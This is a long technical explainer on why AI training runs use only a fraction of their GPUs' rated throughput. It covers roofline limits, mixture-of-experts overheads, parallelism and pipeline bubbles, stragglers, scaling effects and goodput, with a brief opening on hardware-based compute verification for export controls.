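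NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, already collects the data needed to calculate some customers' OFU. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists tensor activity, clock speed, power use and traffic between chips among the data collected, but nothing about the model, its tokens or its code. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use the service, which covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The stated purpose is to verify the chips' identity and location for export-control audits.

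An inspector may not be able to trust the readings, because the monitoring software runs on the operator's machines. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, an administrator can pause the counters, which leaves blank values. This can be legitimate, since some debugging tools need the same hardware. Fleet Intelligence can also check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but NVIDIA offers this only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not the H100. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss building verifiable compute reports into the chips themselves. They caution that such mechanisms would have to withstand physical attacks by well-resourced opponents, possibly including states.

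Measurements from outside the chip avoid some of these problems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests counting chip-hours with electricity meters and rerunning parts of declared programs to count their operations. Converting electricity use into utilization is harder. In Enskat and Wiesner's single-chip tests, power rose roughly in line with MFU, but the relationship differed by chip type. With one text per batch, MFU was below 1.3%, while power was still about 60% of its level at the largest batch size.

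Electrical readings may be better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used an external sensor to record a GPU's current while the GPU was idle or performing inference, then looked for departures from this baseline. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded intervals that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. However, it can fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording the baseline.

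## Why does a single chip run below its rated speed?

During training, a chip's Tensor Cores usually sit idle for some cycles while the chip fetches data or does other kinds of arithmetic. When they are busy, the chip often lowers its clock speed to stay within its power limit. Newer chips and narrower number formats speed up matrix multiplications more than the rest of the work, so they can make a training run faster while lowering its utilization.

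### The roofline model

A chip keeps most of its data in a large main memory outside the circuits that do the arithmetic. An operation usually reads its inputs from this memory and writes its result back. The roofline model, which How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* explains, gives a lower limit on how long this takes. If the chip calculates and moves data at the same time, the slower of the two sets the pace:

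shortest time = the larger of (FLOP ÷ peak throughput) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Whether computation or memory bandwidth limits an operation's speed depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it performs per byte moved. An H100 has a BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s and, according to *FastGRPO* (2025), a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, so an operation needs at least 295 FLOP per byte to reach the peak. The threshold is 312 for the B300, the Blackwell Ultra chip in NVIDIA's GB300 systems, which has a peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s and a bandwidth of 8 TB/s.

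Suppose an H100 multiplies two square BF16 matrices with 8,192 rows and columns. Each number in the result takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, which makes 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP in total. The chip reads two matrices and writes a third, moving 403 million bytes, so it performs about 2,700 FLOP per byte, far above the threshold. The arithmetic takes 1.11 milliseconds at peak speed and the data transfer takes 0.12 milliseconds, so the arithmetic limits the speed.

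Adding two matrices of the same size, element by element, moves the same 403 million bytes but needs only 67 million additions, or one FLOP for every six bytes. The transfer again takes 0.12 milliseconds, during which the H100 averages 0.56 TFLOP/s, about 0.06% of its peak.

The table shows the best possible result when a chip does the multiplication and then the addition. The addition stays in BF16 throughout.

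| Chip and format of the multiplication | Multiplication (ms) | Addition (ms) | Utilization of that format's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 1.11 | 0.12 | 90% |
| B300, BF16 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 90% |
| B300, FP8 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 81% |
| B300, FP4 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 59% |

On the B300, switching from BF16 to FP4 makes the pair of operations four times faster, but utilization drops by a third because the addition takes as long as before.

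### Operations other than matrix multiplication

Real training involves many such small operations. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) timed a layer of BERT on NVIDIA's V100 chips. Matrix multiplication took 61% of the time, as noted earlier. Normalizations, which rescale a list of numbers using a sum or average over the list, took 25.5% of the time but accounted for only 0.17% of the FLOP. Element-wise operations took the other 13.5% of the time and accounted for 0.03% of the FLOP.

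With that split, utilization could not have exceeded 61% even if every multiplication had run at peak speed. Infinitely fast Tensor Cores would have made the layer only about 2.6 times faster.

The share of execution time spent on matrix multiplication differs between models. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts it at about 70% for the dense Llama 3 405B and under 50% for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. A mixture-of-experts layer also has to choose experts, group the tokens by expert and put them back in order, which adds around 9% to the layer's execution time even after optimization.

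A chip can also sit idle while it waits for instructions. An ordinary processor, the CPU, launches each kernel on the GPU, and each launch takes several microseconds. If the kernels finish sooner than that, the GPU has to wait for the next one. A faster GPU makes such waits more likely unless the CPU's work gets faster too. The CPUs in NVIDIA's 72-chip racks are slower at some of this work than those in its older DGX-type machines. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found that common operations took up to 2.97 times as long on the rack CPUs.

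### Matrices that don't fill the tiles

GPU software divides the result of a matrix multiplication into rectangular tiles and assigns them to the chip's processing blocks. If a matrix doesn't divide evenly, the software fills the rest of the last tiles with zeros, and the Tensor Cores multiply the zeros too. With tiles 256 rows high, for example, a matrix of 4,100 rows needs 17 tiles, enough for 4,352 rows, so the chip does 6% more work than the model requires.

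Pedersen and colleagues measured this padding on H100 and GB200 chips. For square matrices with at least 4,096 rows, it added 2–3% to the FLOP on average when the dimensions were multiples of 128, and about 5% when they were arbitrary. The largest overheads were about 9% and 12%, respectively. For matrices with fewer than 512 rows, which large models rarely use, padding could add more than 50%.

Developers can avoid most of this waste by choosing dimensions that suit their chip, but the same dimensions may suit another chip poorly. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* cites gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model whose attention heads each work with 64 numbers per token. Google's recent TPUs need multiples of 256 to fill their matrix units, so these heads fill only a quarter of the width.

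The number of tiles a program splits its work into also affects chip utilization. In the tests for *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), a GB200 had 152 processing blocks available and a B300 had 148. A program that splits its work into 152 equal tiles finishes in one round on the GB200 but needs a second round on the B300, during which 144 of the 148 blocks are idle. Recompiling the program for the B300 solves the problem.

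### Power limits and clock speeds

Large matrix multiplications use so much power that the chip lowers its clock speed. Pedersen and colleagues ran a large BF16 multiplication continuously on an H100 and recorded an average clock speed of 1,352 MHz, compared with the Tensor Cores' maximum of 1,830 MHz. At that average, the chip can't exceed 731 TFLOP/s, or 74% of its rated peak, even if the Tensor Cores are never idle.

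The reduction can be larger on a B300. Tao and colleagues tested groups of BF16 multiplications, some deliberately larger than any they would use in training. As the matrices grew, the median clock speed fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz and throughput fell from 1,366 to 1,163 TFLOP/s. Throughput per MHz barely changed, at 1.16–1.19 TFLOP/s. If each of the 148 blocks can do 8,192 operations per cycle, as on a GB200, the maximum is 1.21, so the Tensor Cores were working at 96–98% of their limit per cycle. The chip still reached only 47–55% of its rated peak, and better scheduling could recover very little of that gap.

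The numbers being multiplied may also affect the speed. When Tao and colleagues replaced random weights with zeros, a single large matrix multiplication took 21% less time and a group of eight took 39% less. Zeros may make the circuits switch less often, which would use less power and allow a higher clock speed. This was a single run without clock or power readings, so the cause is uncertain, but the result is still a reason to distrust benchmarks that fill their matrices with zeros.

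### Small experts

When a batch of tokens passes through a matrix of parameters, the chip can read each parameter once and use it for every token. In BF16, each parameter takes two bytes and needs two FLOP per token in the forward pass. Arithmetic intensity therefore roughly equals the number of tokens, and an H100 needs about 300 tokens per matrix to reach its peak.

A dense model meets this requirement easily because every token uses the same matrices, but a mixture-of-experts model spreads its tokens over many smaller matrices. According to NVIDIA, each of DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts receives only about 128 tokens at a time, while reaching peak speed takes thousands of tokens in practice. With 128 tokens, an H100 can reach at most about 43% of its peak in these multiplications, according to the roofline calculation.

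Splitting a matrix also slows the computation in itself. Tao and colleagues divided one large matrix into four or eight expert-sized ones, without changing the FLOP or the results, and timed both versions on B300s. With up to 128 tokens per expert, the divided version ran at 58–65% of the undivided version's speed, which memory was already limiting. With 256 to 4,096 tokens per expert, it ran at about 94–96%.

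Uneven routing slows the chip further. In another test that held total work constant, median throughput fell from about 96% to 89% of the balanced level as more of the tokens went to a few experts.

### Why faster chips can have lower utilization

Peak arithmetic has grown much faster than memory bandwidth. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025. Their peak 16-bit throughput doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Over ten years, these rates would multiply peak throughput by about 127 and bandwidth by about eight.

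In the latest step, from the H100 to the B300, main-memory bandwidth grew almost as much as the BF16 peak (2.4-fold versus 2.5-fold), but other parts of the hardware fell further behind. The B200, the first Blackwell chip, has 2.25 times the H100's BF16 peak. According to *FlashAttention-4*, though, its fast on-chip memory has the same bandwidth as the H100's, and it has the same number of units for calculating exponentials. Network links out of an eight-chip B200 server also stayed at 400 GB/s, according to *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026).

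Attention uses exponentials to turn its comparison scores into weights. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) gives cycle counts for a typical piece of this work, in which 256 tokens attend to 128 others. The matrix multiplications need 16.8 million FLOP, and a Blackwell processing block performs 8,192 per cycle, so they take 2,048 cycles. The 32,768 exponentials, at 16 per cycle, also take 2,048. On an H100, the multiplications would take 4,096 cycles and the exponentials still 2,048. If the two steps ran one after the other, the Tensor Cores would be idle for a third of the time on an H100 and half the time on a Blackwell B200.

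The B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, computes exponentials twice as fast as the older GB200, but other steps then limit its speed. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* reports one long-text test in which attention ran at 2,945 TFLOP/s on a B300 and 2,998 on a GB200, although the B300's FP4 peak is 1.5 times as high. Attention therefore reached about 20% of the FP4 peak on the B300 and 30% on the GB200.

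NVIDIA's 2026 benchmarks show the effect on complete training steps. NVIDIA ran them on 256 chips, or 1,024 for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, and forced the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts. The step times include communication between chips. The utilization figures below are NVIDIA's throughput divided by the dense peak for the format shown, although parts of the FP8 runs used higher precision.

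| Model | Chip and format | TFLOP/s per chip | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | H100, BF16 | 320 | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | GB200, BF16 | 750 | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | GB200, FP8 | 919 | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B | GB300, FP8 | 974 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H100, FP8 | 368 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200, BF16 | 857 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200, FP8 | 1,048 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB300, FP8 | 1,233 | 25% |

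Number format affected utilization much more than chip generation did. On the GB200, switching from BF16 to FP8 made both models about 22% faster and cut utilization by almost two fifths. Moving Qwen3 from the H100 to the GB200 in BF16 more than doubled its speed but lowered utilization by only two percentage points. DeepSeek-V3's FP8 utilization rose with each newer chip, perhaps because the newer racks have faster links between chips.

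FP8 doesn't double training speed, partly because much of a training step isn't matrix multiplication. The multiplications themselves also speed up by less than the theoretical factor. In Pedersen and colleagues' tests of large matrices on a GB200, FP8 was about 1.8 times as fast as BF16, compared with 2 in theory, and FP4 was about 3.4 times as fast, compared with 4. Part of the shortfall comes from the scaling factors that the chip has to load along with each block of low-precision numbers.

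NVIDIA's next chip, Rubin, may shift the balance again. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) lists Rubin's memory bandwidth as up to 22 TB/s, 2.75 times the B300's, and its Tensor Core throughput per cycle as twice Blackwell's.

### Keeping the Tensor Cores busy

Developers can reduce memory traffic by fusing operations into one kernel, so that intermediate results stay on the chip. In the earlier example, an H100 that adds the second matrix before writing the product to main memory avoids two of the addition's three matrix transfers. Ivanov and colleagues combined fusion with better data layouts and trained the entire BERT model 1.19 times as fast as standard software.

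FlashAttention applies the same idea to attention by working through the comparisons in small pieces, so the chip never has to store the full table of scores in main memory. The newest version also calculates exponentials for one piece while the Tensor Cores work on another. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri et al., 2026) reports that this version reached 1,613 TFLOP/s on a B200, or 71% of the BF16 peak.

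Larger batches help because the chip processes more tokens each time it reads a parameter. They also use more memory, some of which developers can free through activation recomputation. In a test by Tao and colleagues, recomputing every layer reduced peak memory use by about a quarter but lowered throughput by about a fifth, so a larger batch has to more than make up for that loss to be worthwhile.

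## What is lost when training is split across thousands of chips?

Splitting a model across many chips adds to the losses inside each chip, because the chips spend time exchanging data and waiting for one another. When Meta doubled its cluster for Llama 3 405B from 8,192 to 16,384 H100s, MFU fell only from 43% to 41%, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The loss depends heavily on how the developer divides the work. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) reports a 3.1-fold difference in MFU between ways of training the same model on just 512 chips.

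Developers have to split large models because no single chip has enough memory. NVIDIA estimates that training a 405-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 12,900 GB. The parameters take up 810 GB, and the rest holds the gradients (the calculated effect of each parameter on the error), the running averages used to update the parameters, and intermediate results for the backward pass. An H100 has 80 GB, so training would fill at least 161 of them.

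The links between chips differ in speed. NVIDIA's NVLink connects the eight chips in an H100 server or the 72 in a GB200 or GB300 rack. Data leaving the server or rack travels over a network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. On a GB300, NVLink carries 900 GB/s in each direction and the network carries 100 GB/s, according to Sul and colleagues. Developers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic on NVLink.

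### Five ways to divide the work

Large runs usually combine several forms of parallelism.

| Form | What each chip gets | What the chips send | When they wait | Usual link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Different texts | Gradients and updated parameters | End of each step | Network |
| Tensor | Part of every matrix | Partial results | Several times per layer | NVLink |
| Pipeline | A group of layers | Results at the group's edge | Start and end of each step | Network |
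| Expert | Some of the experts | Tokens and the experts' results | Before and after the experts run | NVLink if the group fits |
| Context | Part of each text | Attention data | During attention | Either |

**Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and different texts to process. The groups must average their gradients before each update. With the usual method, each chip sends about two numbers for every parameter it holds, one while adding up the gradients and one while distributing the result. The amount each chip sends is almost the same whether there are ten copies or a thousand.

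At two bytes per number, an H100 with a 50 GB/s network link needs 8 × 10^-11 seconds per parameter to send them. The arithmetic takes six FLOP per parameter per token, or about 6 × 10^-15 seconds per token at the BF16 peak. Dividing the first by the second gives:

communication time ÷ arithmetic time ≈ 13,000 ÷ tokens per copy per step

On 8,192 chips, each copy of Llama 3 405B processed 262,144 tokens per step, so the communication would take about 5% as long as the arithmetic. On 16,384 chips, each copy processed half as many tokens, which doubled the ratio to about 10%. In both cases, the communication could in principle overlap with the arithmetic and add no time to the step.

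Some developers save memory by storing only a fraction of each model copy's parameters on each chip and fetching the rest when needed. This increases traffic between chips, especially if they fetch the parameters again for every small batch. Tao and colleagues abandoned such a design for their mixture-of-experts models and now keep each chip's part of the model in place throughout each training step.

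**Tensor parallelism** splits the matrices within a layer across chips. Each chip calculates a partial result, and the chips have to combine these results before they can continue. They typically do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

A layer of Llama 3 405B has about 3.2 billion parameters and represents each token with 16,384 numbers. If eight GB300s split the layer using tensor parallelism in BF16, each needs at least 0.32 microseconds per token for its share of the forward pass. Combining their results takes another 0.13 microseconds over NVLink, or 1.15 over the network. Without any overlap between communication and arithmetic, this would add about 40% to the time over NVLink and about 360% over the network. Splitting the layer also leaves each chip with smaller matrices, which makes its Tensor Cores less efficient.

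**Pipeline parallelism** splits the model by layers. One group of chips, called a stage, runs the first few layers and passes its results to the next stage. The developer divides each model copy's batch into microbatches so that several stages can work at the same time.

Pipeline parallelism needs little communication. With Llama 3's 16 stages of eight H100s each, a stage would take at least 53 milliseconds to run the forward pass on one 8,192-token text. Sending the results to the next stage takes 0.7 milliseconds if the eight chips share the transfer. The main loss is idle time while the pipeline fills and empties.

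**Expert parallelism** places the experts of an MoE layer on different chips. The chips send each token to its chosen experts and then return the results, an exchange among all the chips in the group. NVIDIA estimates the number of values each chip sends in one direction as:

tokens × experts per token × token width × (chips − 1) ÷ chips

DeepSeek-V3 sends each token, represented by 7,168 numbers, to eight of its 256 experts. If the experts were spread across 64 GB300s and each chip started with 4,096 tokens, each chip would have to send 462 MB in BF16. This would take 0.5 milliseconds over NVLink or 4.6 milliseconds over the network, and returning the results would take the same time again. The experts' arithmetic takes about 1.2 milliseconds at peak speed, so the round trip would take almost as long as the arithmetic over NVLink and about eight times as long over the network. Real systems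 can reduce the traffic, for example by sending a token only once to a server that holds several of its experts.

These calculations assume that the links reach their rated speed. In a test by Sul and colleagues, 64 chips in one rack each sent about 405 MB in 0.64 milliseconds, reaching 70% of NVLink's rated speed. The gap can be much larger, particularly for small messages. Sarkar and colleagues found differences of up to eightfold from estimates based on the links' specifications.

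**Context parallelism** splits long texts across chips. Most operations in a layer process each token separately, but attention compares tokens across the whole text, so the chips must exchange data. Causal masking also makes the work uneven, because tokens near the end attend to more tokens than those near the start. Meta balanced the work by giving each chip an early piece of the text and a late one.

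NVIDIA recommends context parallelism for texts of 8,000 tokens or more and says its overhead usually exceeds its benefit below 4,000. Longer texts can raise utilization because attention adds a lot of arithmetic. In NVIDIA's benchmark of Qwen3-235B on GB300s, lengthening the texts from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens raised FP8 utilization from 19% to 23%, although tokens processed per second fell by three quarters.

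### The pipeline bubble

The idle time in a pipeline is called the bubble, and its size follows from a simple count. Suppose a pipeline has p equal stages and m microbatches, and a stage needs one time slot for the forward and backward passes of a microbatch. Every stage has m slots of work. The last stage can't start until the first microbatch has passed through the other p − 1 stages, and the first stage has to wait at the end for the last microbatch's backward pass to return. Each stage loses p − 1 slots in total, so the whole step takes m + p − 1 slots:

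bubble = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With 16 pipeline stages and 64 microbatches, the bubble, or idle time, is 15 ÷ 79, or 19%, of the step. Some sources divide idle time by working time instead, which gives 15 ÷ 64, or 23%.

Interleaving shrinks the bubble. Each stage gets several small chunks of layers from different parts of the model instead of one large block. With v chunks per stage, a microbatch reaches the next stage in 1/v of the time, so the idle time falls to (p − 1) ÷ v slots:

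bubble with interleaving = (p − 1) ÷ (v × m + p − 1)

| Chunks per stage | Bubble with 16 stages and 64 microbatches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0% |
| 2 | 10.5% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2.8% |

Every extra chunk adds more transfers between stages, and NVIDIA says a middle value often works best.

The formula also assumes that all stages take the same time. In practice, the slowest stage limits the speed of the whole pipeline, and the last stage must also calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary. Meta compensated by removing one layer each from Llama 3's first and last stages. DeepSeek-V3 is harder to balance because it has 61 main layers, some dense and some with experts, plus a module that predicts an additional token. NVIDIA's software lets developers assign different numbers and types of layers to each stage.

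The pipeline bubble explains most of the 3.1-fold spread that Sarkar and colleagues measured. They trained an MoE model with 434 billion parameters (18 billion active) on 512 B200s, varying the number of pipeline stages, expert group size and microbatch size, but left out tensor and context parallelism. With 16 stages, MFU rose steeply as the number of microbatches went from 4 to 16, then levelled off at 10–12% from 64 upwards. The basic bubble formula implies a similar range. Chips are idle for 79% of the step with four microbatches and 19% with 64, a 3.8-fold difference in speed.

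Sarkar and colleagues varied the number of texts per step as well as the layout, and few developers would choose to run four microbatches through 16 stages. The result shows how much a bad configuration can reduce performance, but the range is too wide to use as an uncertainty range for a well-tuned run. A much smaller model on 32 chips had a 2.1-fold spread.

### Hiding communication behind computing

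A chip can often send data while it calculates. During the backward pass, for example, the gradients of the last layers are ready first, so the chips can start averaging them while they work on earlier layers. With perfect overlap, communication and arithmetic together take only as long as the slower of the two. If communication takes 40% as long as the arithmetic, it could in theory add no time to the run.

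In an MoE layer, the experts can't start until their tokens arrive. Developers divide the tokens into chunks so that the chips can send one chunk while processing another. The Tensor Cores run inefficiently if the chunks are too small, and the chips wait a long time for the first chunk if they are too large. Sul and colleagues found that the best size ranged from 512 to 32,768 tokens across their tests, and that their system ran up to 3.53 times as fast with a well-chosen size as with an unsuitable fixed one.

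Their program sends data to the experts, runs the expert calculations and returns the results in a single kernel. When the coding-software company Cursor adopted it for a production run on 512 GB300s, training ran 1.41 times as fast. Cursor's previous system already used a specialised communication library, so even professional training software can have room for large speedups.

Overlapping communication with calculation slows the calculation, because communication takes up some of the chip's processing blocks and memory bandwidth. Tao and colleagues found that this slowdown could exceed the time saved, and dropped two overlap schemes. Overlap also needs memory for the data in transit, so a chip whose memory is already full may have to recompute more of its intermediate results to make room.

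### One slow chip delays all

Chips that exchange results have to wait for the slowest one. A single chip that takes 10% longer than the rest can delay thousands of others, although slack elsewhere in the step may absorb some of the lost time.

Delays also become more likely with scale. If each chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a delay in any given step, and the delays are independent, at least one chip will be delayed in about 2.5% of steps on a cluster of 256 chips and about 63% of steps on a cluster of 10,000.

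While developing *MegaScale*, ByteDance's training system, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that a few machines consistently took about 10% longer than others for the same forward pass. Removing these stragglers improved MFU by about 0.7%. The machines hadn't failed, so they wouldn't have appeared in a log of crashes.

The network and the CPUs can cause delays too. Sarkar and colleagues found that most transfers between servers took similar times, but the slowest took 100 to 1,000 times as long as the median. NVIDIA reports that on clusters of more than 2,000 GPUs, small differences in CPU timing can set off a chain of delays. Its engineers avoided this by rewriting a training program so that the GPUs could complete an entire step without waiting for the CPUs.

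### Two large dense runs

Meta reported the MFU of Llama 3 405B for three configurations, all on H100s in BF16. Each used eight-way tensor parallelism within a server, 16 pipeline stages and about 16.8 million tokens per step.

| Chips | Text length (tokens) | Context parallelism | Copies of the model | TFLOP/s per chip | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | None | 64 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | None | 128 | 400 | 41% |
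| 16,384 | 131,072 | 16-way | 8 | 380 | 38% |

Meta attributes the drop in MFU from 43% to 41% to each copy's batch shrinking from 32 texts to 16. The bubble formula supports this. If each microbatch was one text and each stage had eight chunks of one layer, doubling the cluster would have increased the bubble from 5.5% to 10.5%. That would slow each chip by about 5%, most of the 7% slowdown Meta measured. The number of chunks is an assumption, but without interleaving the bubble on the larger cluster would have been 48%, which is hard to reconcile with an MFU of 41%.

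The drop from 41% to 38% is harder to explain because the longer texts changed both the communication between chips and the kind of arithmetic. All three figures measure training speed only while the run was working, so they exclude the time Llama 3 lost to interruptions.

MegaScale trained a dense 175-billion-parameter model at 55.2% MFU on 12,288 NVIDIA Ampere GPUs, the generation before the H100. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM reached 41.2% on the same task, so MegaScale was 1.34 times as fast.

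Jiang and colleagues tested the contribution of each change on 256 GPUs, adding one after another. MFU rose from 47.7% to 65.3%:

| Change | Gain in MFU (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Running attention and the feed-forward network side by side, and limiting attention to a sliding window | 5.6 |
| Overlapping tensor, pipeline and data communication with computing | 6.2 |
| Faster kernels | 1.7 |
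| Other improvements | 1.1 |
| Tripling the batch with a different update method | 3.0 |

Overlap contributed the most of any single change, but almost half of the gain came from changing the model or the batch. A developer who had already chosen a model design and training method couldn't have adopted those changes freely. The gains may also differ at 12,288 GPUs, where there is more communication to overlap, and they depend on the order in which the developers added the changes.

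### Why mixture-of-experts models are harder to split

Adding parameters to a dense model also adds arithmetic for every token, so although a larger model needs more chips to hold it, each chip still has plenty to calculate while it sends data. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model needs memory for all its experts but performs arithmetic only for the experts chosen for each token. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 18 times as many parameters as it uses for a token.

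Under data parallelism without expert parallelism, each copy of DeepSeek-V3 would keep all the experts together. It would then need about 240,000 tokens per step for the arithmetic to take as long as averaging the gradients on H100s, compared with 13,000 for a dense model. Expert parallelism reduces this problem because each expert receives tokens from many chips, but it requires chips to exchange tokens in every MoE layer.

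Tao and colleagues saw the effect in their early tests, where adding experts slowed training even though the useful arithmetic per token barely changed. Two training runs by Sarkar and colleagues give a rough estimate of its size. Both models had 8.5 billion active parameters and used the same layout, but one had 32 experts per layer and 66 billion total parameters, while the other had 128 experts per layer and 250 billion total parameters. The larger model's MFU was about 8% lower in relative terms. Their performance model overestimated the drop, predicting 36%, but it ranked their four test runs correctly.

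NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 benchmarks, in which FP8 utilization rose from 19% on H100s to 25% on GB300s, show how much the links matter. NVIDIA used quite different layouts on H100s and GB200s:

| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,024 | 256 |
| Tensor parallelism (outside the experts) | 2-way | None |
| Pipeline stages | 8 | 4 |
| Expert parallelism | 64-way, across 8 servers | 64-way, within one rack |
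| Tokens per second per chip | 1,412 | 4,020 |

On the H100s, exchanging tokens between servers would have taken nearly half of each step with standard software. NVIDIA used a faster communication library and overlapped the remaining communication with the experts' arithmetic. Storing intermediate results in FP8 freed the memory needed for this overlap. On the GB200s, the whole expert group was connected by NVLink, so NVIDIA didn't need the overlap. The main bottleneck became the CPUs, which couldn't launch kernels fast enough.

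The GB300 was 18% faster than the GB200, although both have the same peak FP8 throughput. The GB300's larger memory (279 GB compared with 192 GB) may have allowed a more efficient configuration.

Because NVIDIA forced even routing in these tests, no chip had to wait for others that held more popular experts. The benchmarks are therefore likely to overstate the speed of a real run with the same software. But they aren't an upper limit. DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours imply that V3's training processed about 1,540 tokens per second per chip, 9% more than NVIDIA's H100 result, even though DeepSeek's H800s had slower links and its routing wasn't forced to be even.

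### When more chips lower utilization

Adding chips while keeping the total batch the same is called strong scaling. It shortens each step, but every copy of the model gets less work. Take a model that needs 128 chips per copy, arranged in 16 pipeline stages without interleaving, and a batch of 1,024 microbatches:

| Chips | Microbatches per copy | Bubble | Time slots per step |
|---|---|---|---|
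| 2,048 | 64 | 19% | 79 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 32% | 47 |
| 8,192 | 16 | 48% | 31 |

Four times as many chips make the step only about 2.5 times as fast. Interleaving would reduce this inefficiency, but averaging the gradients would also take up a growing share of the step, because each copy of the model would have fewer tokens to process while its gradients stayed the same size. Beyond some point, strong scaling (adding chips without increasing the batch size) has to lower utilization. MegaScale's MFU fell from 59.1% to 55.2% as the cluster grew from 3,072 to 12,288 GPUs with a fixed batch.

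In weak scaling, the batch grows in proportion to the number of chips. Each copy of the model keeps the same number of microbatches and the same pipeline bubble, and each chip sends about the same amount of gradient data. So utilization need not fall much, although stragglers and network congestion still become more likely. In a weak-scaling test with a 530-billion-parameter model, Megatron-LM's MFU fell by 1.6 percentage points as the cluster grew, while MegaScale's stayed almost constant.

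Above a certain batch size, which depends on the model and the stage of training, a larger batch no longer reduces the number of steps proportionally, so the model needs more tokens to reach the same quality. Utilization can stay high even though some of the extra FLOP do little to improve the model.

MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026) includes CoreWeave's results for DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s. CoreWeave used an FP8 format for all three:

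| Chips | Minutes to target | Speed relative to 2,048 chips | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 1.00 | 11,300 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 1.79 | 12,700 |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 2.74 | 16,500 |

The largest run used 46% more chip time than the smallest to reach the same quality. CoreWeave describes this scaling as near-linear, which is fair for the first doubling but not the full range. These times don't directly measure utilization, because runs with larger batches may have needed more tokens to reach the target.

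Over a smaller range, the loss can be very small. NVIDIA (2026) reported in November that its Vera Rubin racks kept more than 97% of their efficiency on the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark when the number of GPUs rose from 256 to 1,024. NVIDIA reports 98.5% for its Megatron Core software on GB300s over the same range. If the batch grew with the cluster, keeping 97% would mean that each step took about 3% longer on four times as many chips.

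## How much time do failures, restarts and checkpoints cost?

The best-documented runs at Meta, ByteDance and Google lost about 3–11% of their time to failures, restarts and checkpoints. Large runs typically lose far more by running below peak speed. But the loss from failures, restarts and checkpoints grows with cluster size, because the chips depend on one another and a single failure usually stops them all.

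### What counts as productive time

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, defines goodput as the time spent computing useful new steps divided by the job's elapsed time. If a 100-hour run spends four hours restarting, two saving checkpoints and three repeating steps lost to a failure, its goodput is 91%. A measure of how long the chips were computing would give 94%, because it would include the repeated steps.

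Meta and ByteDance both report an effective training time ratio (ETTR), but they define it differently. Meta's *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) divides a job's productive time by all the time it spent running or waiting in the queue. It uses "goodput" only for the productive work of an entire cluster. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) excludes queue time from its ETTR. Meta also measures effective training time, which a post by the PyTorch project describes as the share of a job's end-to-end time spent on new data.

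| Measure | Total time it divides by | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Goodput (Gemini 1.0) | Elapsed time of the job | Queueing before the job starts |
| ETTR (Meta's research clusters) | Running and queueing time | Stoppages from users' own errors, as far as Meta can separate them |
| ETTR (ByteDance) | Elapsed time of the job | Queueing before the job starts |
| Effective training time (Meta) | From getting the hardware to shutting down | Waiting for hardware to become free |

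None of these measures covers slow running or spare machines that stand idle.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives a goodput of 97% for Gemini 1.0 and 93% for Gemini 2.5, but the two figures use different definitions. The second comes from *Gemini 2.5* (2025), where 93.4% is the share of time the chips spent computing. About 4.5% of the computed steps were replays, or rollbacks for debugging the model. Excluding those steps lowers the share to about 89%, which is closer to goodput as Google defined it for Gemini 1.0. The 89% figure is also better to multiply by MFU when estimating the FLOP that trained the final model.

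### Why larger clusters stop more often

If chips fail at random and independently, twice as many chips produce twice as many failures in the same period. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) uses this rule to simulate failures on large clusters:

time between failures of the cluster = time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips

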